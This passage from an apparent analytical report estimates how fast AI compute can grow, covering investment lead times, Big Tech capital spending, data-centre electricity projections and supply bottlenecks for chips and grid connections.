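| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
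| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI argues that longer lead times will slow compute growth, because investors will raise spending in steps and wait to see what each step earns. In its analysis, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, though another passage implies eight months. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

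The delay reaches five years only if investors wait for results before each new commitment. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is an increase of 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding one year per order of magnitude just once would delay the cluster by less than two years.

So far, AI companies have increased their spending rather than waiting. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing threefold a year. Fortune's October 2026 report on spending plans implies that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will together invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. That is a 1.8-fold increase, or 0.26 orders of magnitude.

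Money for AI investment is getting tighter. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. Epoch AI puts the industry's capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew 1.8-fold a year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current annual US economic output.

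In the chip industry, costs growing faster than revenue was a poor guide to when progress would slow. The same sign deserves more weight in AI, because spending is one of the components of the AI trend.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are already limiting growth. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned projects far exceed what the grids can now support, so developers won't build all of them.

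Multiplying the components gives a rough idea of how fast the world's AI compute can grow. The IEA's projection adds about 390 terawatt-hours for AI by 2030. If AI facilities used a fifth of data-centre electricity in 2025, their use grows fivefold, or 0.14 OOMs a year. Nvidia's chips have improved by 0.26 OOMs a year in operations per unit of energy. Together that makes 0.40 OOMs a year, or 2.5-fold. (If AI used a third of the electricity in 2025, the result is 2.3-fold.)

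An estimate based on spending gives a similar figure. Investment is growing by 0.26 OOMs a year and AI chips' performance per dollar by 0.17, so the compute that companies buy each year is growing by 0.43 OOMs, or 2.7-fold. Both estimates are well below the fivefold yearly growth of training compute since 2020. The estimate based on electricity may be too high, because much of Nvidia's efficiency gain came from shorter number formats, which cannot get much shorter.

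Shortages of grid connections and components will probably slow growth before a lack of money does, since companies have already planned more data centres than suppliers can equip and connect on time. Engineers know how to make more memory, chip packaging and electrical transformers, so these shortages are more likely to delay growth than to stop it. Funding is less predictable because investors can change their minds within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

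If the leading laboratories' compute growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 19% more slowly if algorithmic progress is independent of compute growth, and 33% more slowly if it is fully coupled to it. AI labour could make up some of that loss, but it would need chips that the laboratories would have to take from experiments, training or paying customers.
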